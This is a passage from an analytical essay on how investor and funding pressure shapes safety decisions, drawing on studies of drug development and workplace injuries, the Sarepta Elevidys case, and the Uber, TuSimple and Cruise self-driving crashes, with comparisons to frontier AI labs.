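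Large companies with many products can also make poor choices under pressure. *Rushed Innovation* examines what big drug companies do after one of their drugs fails in Phase III, which wipes out sales that investors had expected. They buy the rights to more drugs from other developers within a year, which is quick for such deals, and those drugs do worse afterwards.

### Falling markets, hot markets and IPOs

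To separate the effect of investor caution from changes in the drug itself, Mace followed 576 drugs whose listed developers announced a Phase I trial between 2008 and 2015, and recorded whether the market rose or fell in the next 60 days. After a fall, the chance that a drug would go on to Phase II was lower by 40% of its average level. The effect was strongest at companies likely to have trouble raising money. In 2009, for example, Marshall Edwards ended work on a cancer drug because it did not expect to raise enough to finish the trial. Private companies did not react to brief market falls.

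Drugs that survived a falling market were no more likely than others to reach the later phases, so the companies were not using the downturn to weed out their worst drugs. Boyle and Guthrie's model predicts that a company hurries when it fears running out of money, but these companies dropped drugs instead. They could not launch early to avoid running out, because the FDA would not let them.

When money is plentiful, investors also seem to back riskier ideas. In *Investment Cycles and Startup Innovation*, Ramana Nanda and Matthew Rhodes-Kropf (2013) found that start-ups that first raised venture capital in hot markets were more likely to go bankrupt, but those that reached the stock market were worth more and held more patents.

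An IPO brings in money and new shareholders at the same time. Gupta and Kao (2026), in *From Private to Public*, compared drug companies that completed an IPO with others that filed for one and withdrew, using filings from 2000 to 2019. Over the next five years, listing raised the chance that a company ran a trial in a given year by 25 percentage points, or 46%. The chance of running a randomised, blinded or controlled trial rose by 44% to 51%, which Gupta and Kao treat as an improvement in quality. But the chance of running any trial rose by about as much, so the companies may have run more trials of the same kind.

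Nearly all the growth came in disease areas where the company already worked. Listing did not significantly raise the chance of a trial in a new area, and it did not lead companies to test more drugs that work in a new way. Gupta and Kao suggest that shareholder scrutiny makes managers prefer familiar areas. If so, an IPO speeds up a developer without encouraging it to enter new areas. The comparison with companies that withdrew their IPOs is imperfect, because some probably withdrew after investors doubted their drugs, and weaker companies would have run fewer trials anyway.

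### Injuries at companies under financial pressure

We can learn little about safety investment from drug trials, because the regulator sets much of the testing. Factory operators have more freedom to postpone repairs or cut training, and doing so may never cause an accident. After an explosion killed 15 workers at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, the US Chemical Safety Board partly blamed a cost-saving decision not to replace a worn valve. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) recount the case in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* and ask whether such decisions are common enough to show up in national injury records.

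Cohn and Wardlaw matched the records of about 25,000 workplaces from 2002 to 2009 with the accounts of the 2,251 listed companies that owned them. When a company's debt rose by 22 percentage points of its assets (one standard deviation), injuries at its workplaces in the following year were 5.6% higher than average. Injuries were related to debt in earlier years but not in later ones, so the cost of accidents probably did not drive companies into debt. Companies with more cash had fewer injuries, but this link disappeared when Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace with itself over time. An earlier, smaller study by Filer and Golbe found fewer safety violations at companies with more debt.

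To get closer to cause and effect, Cohn and Wardlaw used three events that changed companies' cash flow for reasons unrelated to safety:

- In 2004 Congress let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%, and they brought back $312 billion.
- In the financial crisis, companies that happened to have a lot of debt falling due in 2008 struggled to replace it.
- Rising oil prices gave oil producers more money to spend on their other businesses.

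In each test they compared affected workplaces with similar unaffected ones. Their estimates imply that a one-standard-deviation rise in cash flow lowers injuries by 8% to 12%. The oil test is the weakest of the three because it covers only 150 workplaces owned by 19 companies, but the three events were independent and the results agree.

More money does not always make work safer, because it often arrives when stopping work costs the most. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) separated the effect of extra cash from the effect of costlier stoppages in American metal mines. When world metal prices rose, injuries and safety violations increased, since every hour of lost production cost the mine more. When a change raised only the mine's cash flow, injuries fell. For a frontier lab, a surge in customer demand resembles the first case and a large funding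 round resembles the second, and an AI boom usually brings both.

Lenders can add to the pressure when a company breaks a condition of its loan, because they gain the power to press for cost cuts. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) reports more injuries and illnesses after such breaches.

The most direct test of stock market pressure uses analysts' profit forecasts. A listed company's shares can fall sharply if it misses them. eBay lost 22% of its value after missing one by one cent, according to *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017), on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. Companies that exactly meet or just beat the forecast probably include many that would have fallen slightly short without a final effort to raise profits.

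Caskey and Ozel (2017), *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, compared companies that met or just beat their earnings forecasts with ones that missed or comfortably beat them, using injury data on 868 companies from 2002 to 2011. About one worker in 24 was injured at companies in the first group, against one in 27 at the others. After adjusting for other differences, Caskey and Ozel found injury rates 5% to 15% higher in periods when a company met or just beat its forecast. Those companies had also increased workloads and made unusually deep cuts to discretionary spending.

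The extra injuries at companies that landed just above a forecast seem to come from the effort to reach the target. Companies do not land there at random, so a hidden weakness could explain both the narrow success and the injuries. But companies that missed their forecasts were presumably weaker still, and they had fewer injuries.

### Listed and private owners

If the stock market makes companies neglect safety, their safety should improve when they leave it. Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2020), in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, studied 244 listed companies that private equity firms took off the stock market between 1997 and 2007. These firms buy whole companies with a mixture of investors' money and debt. Annual injuries per hundred employees fell by 0.74 to 1.00, or 11% to 15%, compared with similar workplaces in the same industry. The fall began in the second year after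 the buyout and lasted at least until the fourth. Inspectors also found violations less often, so the companies probably were not just hiding injuries.

The fall was larger at companies that many analysts had followed or whose big shareholders had traded often. It was also larger than after buyouts of companies that were already private. This suggests that the stock market had shortened managers' horizons, but Cohn and colleagues call their conclusions on that point speculative. Buyouts also change much else, and the executives interviewed for the study mentioned closer monitoring and a return to the company's main business. Debt usually rises too, and the improvement seemed smaller where debt rose most.

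Patient safety, by contrast, worsened after private equity firms took over hospitals, probably because of short staffing, according to research by Song and colleagues described in HealthExec's *When private equity moves in, safety performance falls off*. One possible reason for the difference is that owners pay for worker injuries through lost time and claims, while patients themselves bear much of the harm from poor care.

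*Is Public Equity Deadly?* (Gilje and Wittry, 2021) compares the same American coal mines under private and listed owners. Under listed owners, output per hour rose by 13%. Violations that inspectors thought unlikely to cause an accident rose by nearly 57%, while those they thought likely to cause one did not increase. Deaths rose by about four times the average rate. Managers of listed companies seem to have accepted more hazards that rarely cause accidents, a few of which led to accidents.

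The whole effect came from years when coal prices were falling. Gilje and Wittry argue that distant shareholders can't tell bad luck from bad management, so managers take risks to keep results up. This is compatible with the finding that injuries in metal mines rise when prices do. High prices can make any mine keep working when it should stop, and low prices put extra pressure on managers who answer to the stock market.

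Other researchers find that listed companies are safer. *Does Sunlight Kill Germs?* (2022) reports fewer injuries at listed firms than at comparable private ones, with a gap of about 8% per hour worked before any adjustment, according to its appendix. It attributes the difference to outside attention. The media cover safety problems at listed firms more, and regulators inspect these firms more often and fine them more. Where local newspapers closed, injuries rose more at listed firms than at private ones. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* reports that companies followed by more analysts have fewer injuries and discuss safety more on their calls with investors. Analysts can evidently make a company safer by asking questions, although setting a profit target that the company barely reaches can make it less safe.

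### What a required test changes

When investors pulled back, drug companies dropped whole drugs, because they could not sell one after cheaper, less thorough trials. Companies with factories and mines that were short of money kept producing, and more of their workers got hurt. A shortage of money leads to fewer products when someone outside the company decides how much safety work a product needs, but a company that decides for itself can release the same products with less safety work. Frontier labs are closer to the factories, because they largely choose their own tests and decide what counts as passing.

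Too much money causes a different problem. The cash-rich young companies in Guedj and Scharfstein's sample used their money to continue with drugs that investors might have refused to fund. The trial system limited the harm to wasted money and to patients in the Phase II trials, since only one of the 31 drugs went further. Guenzel and Liu found a modest but statistically insignificant rise in harmful side effects among drugs that reached the market only because a delay had made the company more committed to them. An AI lab with plenty of cash can also persist with a model after worrying test results, but it can release that model to millions of people without an equivalent of a Phase III trial.

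Outside checks may also matter more once a company has listed. Gilje and Wittry found that when regulators moved mine inspectors' offices further away, violations rose at listed mines but not at private ones. They also cite Christensen and colleagues, who found that safety improved and productivity fell after Congress made listed mine owners publish their safety records in financial reports. A lab that goes public could therefore become safer or more dangerous, depending on how closely outsiders can examine its testing. Counting minor incidents would not be enough, because the coal mines' extra risk was mostly in rare accidents, which also matter most for AI.

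The evidence on workplace injuries probably understates the problem for AI. A company bears part of the cost when its own workers get hurt, and Cohn and Wardlaw found that companies were worth about 6% less for each standard-deviation increase in injuries. An AI lab may bear much less of the cost when its model harms people outside the company. Required tests protect people only to the extent that the regulator enforces them, and a company can ask for an exception, as Sarepta did for its gene therapy.

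## Sarepta: a gene therapy extended to more patients

Sarepta Therapeutics, an American company that develops treatments for rare muscle diseases, twice won FDA permission to sell a gene therapy before any trial had met its goal of showing that patients moved better. The therapy, Elevidys, treats Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited disease that mostly affects boys. Patients' muscles lack dystrophin, a protein that keeps muscle cells intact. Most patients lose the ability to walk by their early teens, and many die in their twenties or thirties.

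Doctors give Elevidys once, through a vein. A modified virus carries a gene into the muscles, which then make a shortened form of dystrophin, about a third of the normal size. Doctors cannot remove the gene afterward, and the treatment leaves antibodies that would probably stop a second dose from working. Sarepta priced it at $3.2 million per patient, according to AJMC (2024).

### Selling before the evidence is complete

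Accelerated approval lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease before it has good Phase III results. The company relies on a surrogate, a measurement reasonably likely to predict a benefit, while it runs the trial that should confirm the benefit.

In real-options terms, accelerated approval is an early exercise that lets the company earn money while the trial runs. The FDA can later narrow or withdraw the approval, so the company can lose the market, but a patient cannot reverse the decision to be treated.

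Elevidys received accelerated approval in June 2023 for boys aged four and five who could still walk, based on a surrogate measure, the amount of shortened dystrophin in their muscles. Four months later, EMBARK, a placebo-controlled trial in 125 boys who could walk, missed its main goal. After a year, treated boys did not score significantly better than the placebo group on a standard scale of movement, although they did better on some secondary measures, such as how quickly they stood up from the floor.

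Sarepta asked for a wider label anyway, and in June 2024 the FDA granted it. Patients aged four and over who could walk got traditional approval, and patients who could no longer walk got accelerated approval, according to the agency's announcement, reprinted in MLO's *FDA expands approval of gene therapy for patients with Duchenne muscular dystrophy*. Peter Marks, who then ran the FDA's centre for biological products, overruled his own reviewers. AJMC quotes their objection that the data "cast significant uncertainty regarding the benefits of the treatment."

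Extending the therapy to patients who could not walk was a clear case of domain expansion, because EMBARK had not tested it on them. These patients are usually older and heavier, and they receive more of the virus because doctors set the dose by body weight.

### Three deaths and a refusal

In March 2025 Sarepta announced that a teenage boy had died of liver failure after treatment, and in June it announced a second such death. Neither boy could walk. Sarepta stopped shipments for other patients who could not walk while experts considered adding an immune-suppressing drug.

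A third death became public on July 17, that of a 51-year-old man in a Phase I trial of another Sarepta gene therapy, for a different muscle disease. The media revealed the death and Sarepta told investors the next day, according to Pharmaceutical Technology's *Sarepta halts Elevidys shipments following FDA pressure*. Sarepta argued that the two therapies differed in dose and manufacture. The FDA was concerned that both used the same virus, according to Muscular Dystrophy News' *Sarepta voluntarily halts Elevidys shipments in US after FDA request*.

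On July 18 the FDA put Sarepta's trials in that second disease on hold and asked the company to stop all shipments of Elevidys. Sarepta refused, telling families in its *Duchenne Community Letter 7.18.2025* (2025) that it would keep supplying patients who could walk. Three days later it announced a temporary pause, which it said would allow time to answer the agency's requests.

After a short pause, Sarepta had resumed shipments for ambulatory patients by July 30. It did so on the FDA's recommendation, after investigators concluded that the death of an eight-year-old boy in Brazil was unrelated to the therapy (AABB, *Sarepta Resumes Select Gene Therapy Shipments Following FDA Recommendation*, 2025). So Sarepta had a reasonable medical case for continuing to treat boys who could walk, even if refusing was a poor way to make it.

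In November 2025 the FDA (2025) removed non-ambulatory patients from the label, added a boxed warning (its most prominent kind) about liver failure, and ordered Sarepta to follow 200 treated patients, each for at least a year.

### What investors rewarded and punished

Sarepta also sold three older Duchenne drugs, which brought in $965.6 million of its $1,864.3 million in product revenue in 2025 (Sarepta, 2026). Their sales were barely growing, so most of the company's growth value in 2024 depended on Elevidys.

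The table gives the change in the closing share price on the main days, with the S&P 500 index of large American companies for comparison. Each dollar figure is the price change multiplied by the number of shares at the time, roughly 95 to 105 million.

| Date | News | Sarepta | S&P 500 | Change in valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 21, 2024 | Wider label | +30% | −0.2% | +$3.5 billion |
| March 18, 2025 | First death | −27% | −1.1% | −$2.7 billion |
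| June 16, 2025 | Second death, shipments to non-ambulatory patients stop | −42% | +0.9% | −$1.5 billion |
| July 18, 2025 | Third death, reports that the FDA will ask for a halt | −36% | 0.0% | −$0.8 billion |
| November 4, 2025 | Failed trial of two of the older drugs | −34% | −1.2% | −$0.9 billion |

Movement in the overall market explains almost none of this. The EMBARK results had been public for eight months by June 2024, and the FDA's decision that month added no new data, so investors were paying for more customers. Acute serious liver injury was already a known side effect, and investors may have allowed for that risk and still thought the wider label worth $3.5 billion.

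Sarepta's shares fell on July 18 because of the third death and the prospect of losing all Elevidys sales, not because the company had defied the regulator. Satija (2025), in *US FDA to request Sarepta to stop all shipments of gene therapy*, reported the shares down nearly 35% that afternoon, when the request was still only expected. The FDA disclosed Sarepta's refusal that evening, after trading had closed.

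The first death cut the share price by a smaller percentage than the second death or the July news, but shareholders lost more money because the price was much higher in March. Sarepta was worth roughly $15 billion after the label was widened and about $2 billion by the time of the FDA's request. The bank research described earlier suggests that owners take more risks when they have little left to lose. Sarepta's refusal fits that pattern, but a company that believed its product was safe for boys who could walk might have refused at any valuation.

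Elevidys sales stayed low after the pause ended, falling from about $657 million in the first half of 2025 to $200 million in the first half of 2026. Sarepta mainly blames the narrower label, and doctors' and families' doubts probably contributed. In January 2026, the shares fell by as much as 15.2% in a day when quarterly Elevidys sales came in at $110 million instead of the expected $122 million, according to Bloomberg's *Sarepta Falls After Gene Therapy Elevidys Misses Estimates* (2026).

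Sarepta also cut its research and development spending to $91.3 million in the second quarter of 2026, less than half the amount a year earlier, after dropping some projects and laying off staff. Its longtime chief executive retired in July. By November its valuation was about $1.8 billion, based on the price-to-sales ratio in Garza (2026), in *Financial Review*. Not all of the $13 billion decline since June 2024 came from the deaths, because the older drugs also had problems.

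### Would a year's delay have paid?

Suppose that in June 2024 Sarepta had accepted the wider label only for boys who could walk and spent another year testing the therapy on those who could not. Under the waiting rule from the real options section, the delay would have made sense for shareholders if the drop in the chance of disaster outweighed the lost cash and the losses from competition and funding trouble.

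Rivals were a small threat. Pfizer's competing gene therapy had failed its own Phase III trial earlier that month, and others were further behind. Sarepta did not urgently need funding either, because its older drugs earned nearly $1 billion a year. The main cost of a delay would have been later profits. Even if the entire $3.5 billion gain came from non-ambulatory patients, which overstates their share, a one-year delay at a 10% required return would have cost about $0.3 billion. Losing a year of protection from competitors as well might bring that to $0.5 billion.

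Shareholders lost a total of $5 billion on the three days when news about deaths came out. A delay would therefore have paid off for them if it had cut the chance of such a loss by more than 6 to 10 percentage points.

Whether it could have done so depends on what a study would have found. The FDA says the patients who died went into hospital less than two months after treatment, so a study would not need to last long, but it would need enough patients. If a treatment kills a fraction r of patients, the chance of at least one death among n patients is 1 − (1 − r)^n. At a death rate of 1%, that chance is 22% in a study of 25 patients and 87% in a study of 200.

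Managers in 2024 did not know the death rate. If they thought it equally likely to be 1% or close to zero, the small study would have reduced the chance of an unpleasant surprise by about 11 percentage points, barely enough to justify the delay. The large study would have reduced it by 43 points, but slowly, since Elevidys sales for all patients in 2025 correspond to only about 280 infusions at list price. Two years of delay might have cost $0.6 billion to $1 billion, and a reduction of 12 to 20 points would have covered that. On these rough numbers, a large study looks worthwhile even counting only the benefit to shareholders.

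The calculation overstates the benefit of delay in one respect. A study of 200 patients with a 1% death rate would have two expected deaths, as many as Sarepta announced among non-ambulatory Elevidys patients, and deaths in a trial also hurt a share price. A study is safer for patients only if it monitors them more closely, stops sooner or tests a way to protect them. Sarepta is now running the last kind, giving non-ambulatory patients sirolimus, an immune-suppressing drug, alongside Elevidys. It expects 12-week results in early 2027, according to Fierce Pharma's *Sarepta’s new CEO Michael Severino faces critical milestones to prove growth*. It could have run this study before selling to these patients.

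### Families who did not want to wait

A boy with Duchenne loses muscle every year and does not get it back, so waiting harms him. Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy (PPMD), an American organisation of affected families, wrote in *FDA Expands ELEVIDYS Label Indication for Ages 4 Years and Older* (2024) that it was "excited" about the wider label. When Sarepta paused shipments a year later, PPMD called the events "unsettling". Families had lobbied for access for years, and many knew the data well.

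Later results strengthened their argument for boys who can still walk. In January 2026 Sarepta reported that boys treated at ages four to seven were doing significantly better on key measures of movement after three years (PPMD's *Sarepta Shares Topline Three-Year EMBARK Data for ELEVIDYS in Ambulatory Duchenne Patients* (2026)). The boys on placebo had received the therapy after the first year, so the company had to compare treated boys with records of untreated patients elsewhere, which is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison. Still, it is possible that EMBARK missed its goal because a year was too short. When the FDA widened the label, CGTLive (2024) quoted an interviewee who had made this point at a conference. If so, a regulator that insisted on a clear one-year result would have deprived these boys of years of better movement.

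The argument is much weaker for patients who can no longer walk, who had the least evidence of benefit and received the most virus. BioCentury's *FDA's label changes to Sarepta's Elevidys address physician concerns* (2025) describes the narrower label as answering worries that doctors had raised from the start. Waiting also had option value for these patients. Elevidys is only for patients without antibodies to its virus, so a boy who takes it now may rule himself out of a safer version later. Some families would reasonably take that chance, since a boy with failing muscles may not have time to wait.

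Families' demands also make it hard to isolate investors' influence. Sarepta's shareholders, its managers and many of its customers all wanted the wider label, and the FDA official who made the decision sided with them against his staff. The 30% rise in Sarepta's share price shows that investors welcomed the expansion, but not that the company would have asked for less without them.

### What the FDA did, and what carries over to AI

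The FDA decided which groups of patients Sarepta could sell to, and it could change that decision for each group separately. No regulator in America or Europe requires a lab to show that a general-purpose AI model is safe in each new area of use before releasing it for that use. The FDA also collected reports of harm from across the country, and its database had flagged fatal liver damage in non-ambulatory patients as a possible safety signal in the first quarter of 2025.

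The FDA had the most power before a product went on sale. It could halt Sarepta's trials immediately, but with an approved product it began by asking the company to stop, and the company could refuse. The agency had more control over Capricor, another company with a Duchenne treatment. In November 2026 it rejected Capricor's cell therapy for the second time since 2025, accusing the company of "serious data integrity violations" (Wu (2026), in *FDA again turns back Capricor Duchenne cell therapy*). Capricor never got to sell the therapy based on the disputed data. If the therapy works, though, the delay is hurting patients.

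The comparison with AI is limited because an AI model can harm people who never agreed to use it, and investigators may struggle to prove the cause. Elevidys harmed patients within weeks, their families had chosen the treatment, and nobody doubted which company had made it. Sarepta's shareholders then lost billions of dollars, far more than most AI developers could expect to lose over two deaths. AI also spreads faster, since a lab can release a new model to millions of people in a day, while Sarepta treated a few hundred patients a year, which gave the FDA time to act after the second death. However, a lab can withdraw a model it hosts, whereas Elevidys can't be removed from a patient who has received it.

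## Uber, TuSimple and Cruise: driverless milestones and three crashes

Sarepta needed the FDA's permission for each new group of patients. Developers of self-driving vehicles in America have had more freedom, because the federal government has mostly offered them guidance and left testing permits to the states. Uber, TuSimple and Cruise ran self-driving vehicles on public roads while investors valued them at billions of dollars for services that barely existed. Each had a crash that led to an investigation, and reporters or investigators later described what had happened inside the company.

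### Uber: managers who feared closure

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own self-driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian to die in a crash with an autonomous vehicle. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and found that it had detected Herzberg in time but never recognised her as a pedestrian (*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, 2019).

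| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classes her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The software switches between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | It classes her as a bicycle that will not enter the car's lane |
| 1.5 | It classes her as an unknown object partly in the lane and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It finds a bicycle directly ahead and holds back emergency braking for one second |
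| 0.2 | It sounds an alert and starts to slow the car gently |
| 0.02 | The operator turns the steering wheel |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded the record of her previous positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. Uber had also not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

Uber built in the one-second pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. After the pause, the car would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it slowed gradually and alerted the operator. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's system was driving, so the car relied on the operator to intervene in an emergency. She was streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and attributed several contributing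 failures to Uber's inadequate safety culture.

Until autumn 2017 Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to log problems. It then cut this to one, and told the NTSB that the change let it run more test vehicles. Some staff had objected on safety grounds, according to Fortune (2018). The unit had no dedicated safety manager and seldom checked the video from inside its cars, but in the eleven months before the crash it still caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule and dismissed nine. So when Uber made one operator the last safeguard, it knew that operators got distracted.

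Uber's self-driving unit was far behind its rivals. It was struggling to reach a target of 13 miles between human interventions in Arizona, while Waymo, Google's former self-driving project, reported nearly 5,600 in California (Wakabayshi (2018), *Uber’s self-driving cars were struggling before Arizona crash*). The companies drove on different roads, but that can't explain a gap of more than 400 times. Dara Khosrowshahi, who became Uber's chief executive in 2017, had considered closing the unit before deciding that it mattered to Uber's future (Boing Boing (2018), quoting the New York Times).

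In 2018, Business Insider interviewed seven current and former employees and read internal emails. It reported that the unit's leaders planned to take Khosrowshahi on a demonstration ride around April 2018 and to hold a large public demonstration at the end of the year. A planning document from November 2017 allowed one "bad experience" per ride at the public event. Two days later, engineers announced they were switching off the car's ability to brake hard or swerve sharply in an emergency. They said this was for safety, because sudden moves can startle other drivers and the operator was supposed to take over. One employee pointed out that the change might also make the ride smoother.

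Some employees also received bonuses for reaching milestones quickly. Uber later conceded in its safety report that some of its measures of progress had created "perverse incentives". If a unit counts the miles its cars drive without human help, its operators have a reason not to intervene. A manager had raised safety concerns days before the crash, according to *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018).

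Uber's self-driving unit resembles the drug companies in Guedj and Scharfstein's study, whose managers had only one product and kept it going. Directors in the unit earned around $1 million a year and would have lost their jobs if Khosrowshahi had closed it. But there is little sign that investors asked for speed. The reports of investor pressure date from after the crash and describe demands to spend less. By August 2018, investors had told Uber to sell the unit, which was losing $125 million to $200 million a quarter (The Star, 2018). By the following March, they wanted Khosrowshahi to spin it off or find outside money (Fortune, 2019).

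If investors had been making the same complaint in 2017, they could have caused the haste unintentionally, because managers who may lose their funding need to show results. Boyle and Guthrie's model includes the same fear of running out of money, except that here the money came from a parent company. In their accounts, however, the employees mentioned Khosrowshahi and the competition, not Uber's shareholders.

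New investors still backed Uber's self-driving unit after the crash. Uber stopped testing for nine months and restarted on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 miles an hour. In April 2019, while the unit was still confined to that loop, Toyota, the car-parts maker Denso and SoftBank's Vision Fund agreed to invest in it at a valuation of $7.25 billion. BNN Bloomberg (2020), which puts the valuation at $8 billion, reports that the deal helped silence critics because Uber no longer had to bear the costs alone. By then the unit was running fewer than ten cars a week on public roads, and Uber sold it at the end of 2020. Fortune (2024) attributes the unit's decline to both lost trust and Uber's drive to become profitable.

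Several billion dollars of growth value therefore remained after a death, a long halt and a critical federal investigation. The case for caution depends on an accident destroying most of a company's growth value, and Uber's managers could reasonably have concluded that it would not.

### TuSimple: a date promised to shareholders

TuSimple, a San Diego company developing self-driving trucks, went public in April 2021 at a valuation of $8.5 billion. It was the first self-driving truck company to do so, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Self-Driving Truck Accident Draws Attention to Safety at TuSimple* (2022). It had told investors to expect a truck on public roads with nobody aboard by the end of that year. It missed its revenue targets for both 2020 and 2021 by a wide margin, so demonstrations were the main evidence of progress it could offer.

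In December 2021 a TuSimple truck drove 80 miles in Arizona with an empty cab. The state's transport department and the police cooperated with the test (Supply Chain Digest's *TuSimple Accident Raises Concerns* (2022)). People familiar with the project told The Wall Street Journal that TuSimple had completed fewer than half of its goal of 500 practice runs, and that its security teams learned of the trip only afterwards. TuSimple replied that it had gone ahead "after addressing any and all legitimate concerns."

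Of the three companies, TuSimple comes closest to having skipped safety work to meet a deadline it had given investors, but the evidence is circumstantial. It met the deadline with less than half the planned practice, though no published account shows that the deadline was the reason.

On April 6, 2022, a TuSimple truck with a safety driver and an engineer aboard suddenly turned left on a motorway in Tucson, crossed the road and hit a concrete barrier. Nobody was hurt. An internal report found that the people in the cab had not restarted the self-driving system properly before switching it on, so it carried out a left-turn command that was two and a half minutes old.

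TuSimple publicly blamed human error and described the damage as a minor scrape, according to The Drive's *TuSimple’s Self-Driving Semi Truck Crash Veers Into Renewed Scrutiny*. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University told The Wall Street Journal that this was misleading. They said a truck should ignore commands more than a few hundredths of a second old, and nobody should be able to switch on a system that isn't working. TuSimple added the second of these safeguards after the crash, and a former engineer called it long overdue. Federal truck regulators closed their inquiry without a penalty (TuSimple (2023)).

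Some complaints about safety at TuSimple predate its stock market listing. In March 2021 John Lindland, once its most senior safety official, sued the company, alleging that it had fired him for refusing to approve safety standards it had not met. He also alleged that Xiaodi Hou, the founder, had ideas tested on public roads without regard for safety rules. TuSimple denied the allegations. The company was already close to an IPO when Lindland sued, so the lawsuit doesn't rule out investor pressure, but it suggests a habit of rushing that began before TuSimple had public shareholders.

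Aurora and Embark, two other developers of self-driving trucks, also went public in 2021, and investors were just as eager for results from them. But both kept people in their trucks on public highways because the technology had not met their own safety standards. TuSimple probably acted differently because of Hou, its largest shareholder, who became chief executive and chairman in March 2022. Former employees said he had pushed out executives who might have resisted his rush to market.

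By August 2022 TuSimple's shares had lost more than 86% of their peak value, partly because investors had turned against companies that were years from earning significant revenue. TuSimple had also pushed back delivery of its trucks by a year. On the Monday after the truck crash became widely known, the shares fell 9.7%, a small part of the total decline. The company later renamed itself CreateAI and moved into video games.

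### Cruise: a $50 billion target

General Motors (GM) bought a majority of Cruise, a San Francisco developer of driverless taxis, or robotaxis, in 2016. In May 2018 SoftBank's Vision Fund agreed to invest $2.25 billion in Cruise. It would pay $900 million at once and the other $1.35 billion when Cruise's cars were ready for commercial use (Fortune (2018)). The second payment rewarded speed because it depended on reaching that milestone.

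By 2021 Cruise had raised a $2.75 billion round at a valuation above $30 billion, according to CryptoRank. It had almost no revenue, so nearly all of that valuation was growth value. That October GM told investors that it would double its annual revenue by 2030, with about $50 billion a year coming from Cruise (Space Daily). GM's target for Cruise in 2025 was $1 billion, so Cruise would have had to more than double its revenue every year for the next five years to reach the 2030 figure.

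SoftBank's condition seems to have had less influence than the size of the payment suggests. Cruise's cars were not ready, and it went without the second payment of $1.35 billion for almost four years rather than launch early. When it started carrying people without a driver in San Francisco in early 2022, co-founder Kyle Vogt announced that "we've officially hit that milestone" (Robotics 24/7's *Cruise to Get $1.35B More From SoftBank to Commercialize Autonomous Vehicles*).

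But SoftBank did not invest the $1.35 billion, according to IoT World Today's *GM Ups Stake in Cruise*. In March 2022 GM bought SoftBank's stake for $2.1 billion and made the investment itself. SoftBank received more than twice the $900 million it had originally invested, a year and a half before the crash.

The deal also ended talk of an IPO. Dan Ammann, Cruise's chief executive until he was ousted in December 2021, was believed to want a listing, while GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, wanted Cruise's help with driver-assistance features for GM's own cars (Hetzner (2022), in *GM shuts the door on a Cruise IPO*). Ammann's successor, Vogt, said Cruise had plenty of cash and an IPO would be a distraction. Cruise therefore expanded fastest after it had lost its most demanding outside investor, when it had no funding round or listing to prepare for.

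By 2023 Cruise had extended its driverless service from San Francisco to Phoenix and Austin. San Francisco's emergency services counted nearly 75 incidents in which self-driving cars got in the way, for example by blocking fire stations or driving over hoses. In August, state regulators allowed the robotaxi companies to expand there anyway. Seven days later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, injuring a passenger (WPR's *Driverless car startup Cruise’s no good, terrible year*). California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues permits for driverless cars, then asked Cruise to halve its fleet.

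On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her too. The car stopped. Its software then mistook the crash for a side impact and moved the car about 20 feet to pull over, with the woman trapped underneath. Cruise called its car's first contact with her unavoidable. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) faults the software for tracking the other car and the pedestrian a few feet away without recognising that they were about to collide, and for moving the car even though several sensors had detected her under it.

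Over the next day Cruise met regulators and played, or tried to play, a video of the whole crash. Technical problems kept some regulators from seeing the dragging, and nobody from Cruise mentioned it aloud (ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*). Three weeks later California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, citing the danger to the public and the missing information. Cruise then stopped driverless rides in every city.

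Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. In its report, published in January 2024, the firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to deceive them. Vogt had resigned by then. Cruise removed nine other leaders and laid off 24% of its workforce, according to CBT News.

Cruise offered $75,000 to settle a California case that could have cost it $1.5 million (Fortune (2024)). Later in 2024 it agreed to pay $1.5 million to the federal road-safety regulator for incomplete crash reports and $500,000 to the Justice Department for submitting a false one. The two federal payments total about 0.02% of what GM spent on Cruise.

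In December 2024 GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis. GM (2024) cited the time and money needed to expand and an "increasingly competitive robotaxi market", and expected to save more than $1 billion a year. The company did not mention the crash. GM had invested more than $10 billion in Cruise since 2016, according to Reuters' *GM to exit loss-making Cruise robotaxi business* (2024).

It is harder to say who set Cruise's pace in 2023. GM's shareholders may have, since GM had given them revenue targets that Cruise could meet only by growing very fast. Billy Riggs, an academic who studies autonomous vehicles, thought the targets probably assumed that Cruise would expand at full speed (Riggs, in *On GM & Cruise*). But a company can also choose ambitious targets because its managers already want to move fast. Cruise was spending about $2 billion a year, so each year of slower growth was expensive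 for GM even without pressure from shareholders.

Competition is at least as good an explanation for Cruise's rapid expansion. Hetzner describes the prize as being first to grow large enough to undercut taxis with human drivers, and Cruise was racing Waymo for it in the same city. The Quinn Emanuel investigation can't show which explanation is right, because it examined what Cruise told regulators after the crash and not why the company had expanded so quickly.

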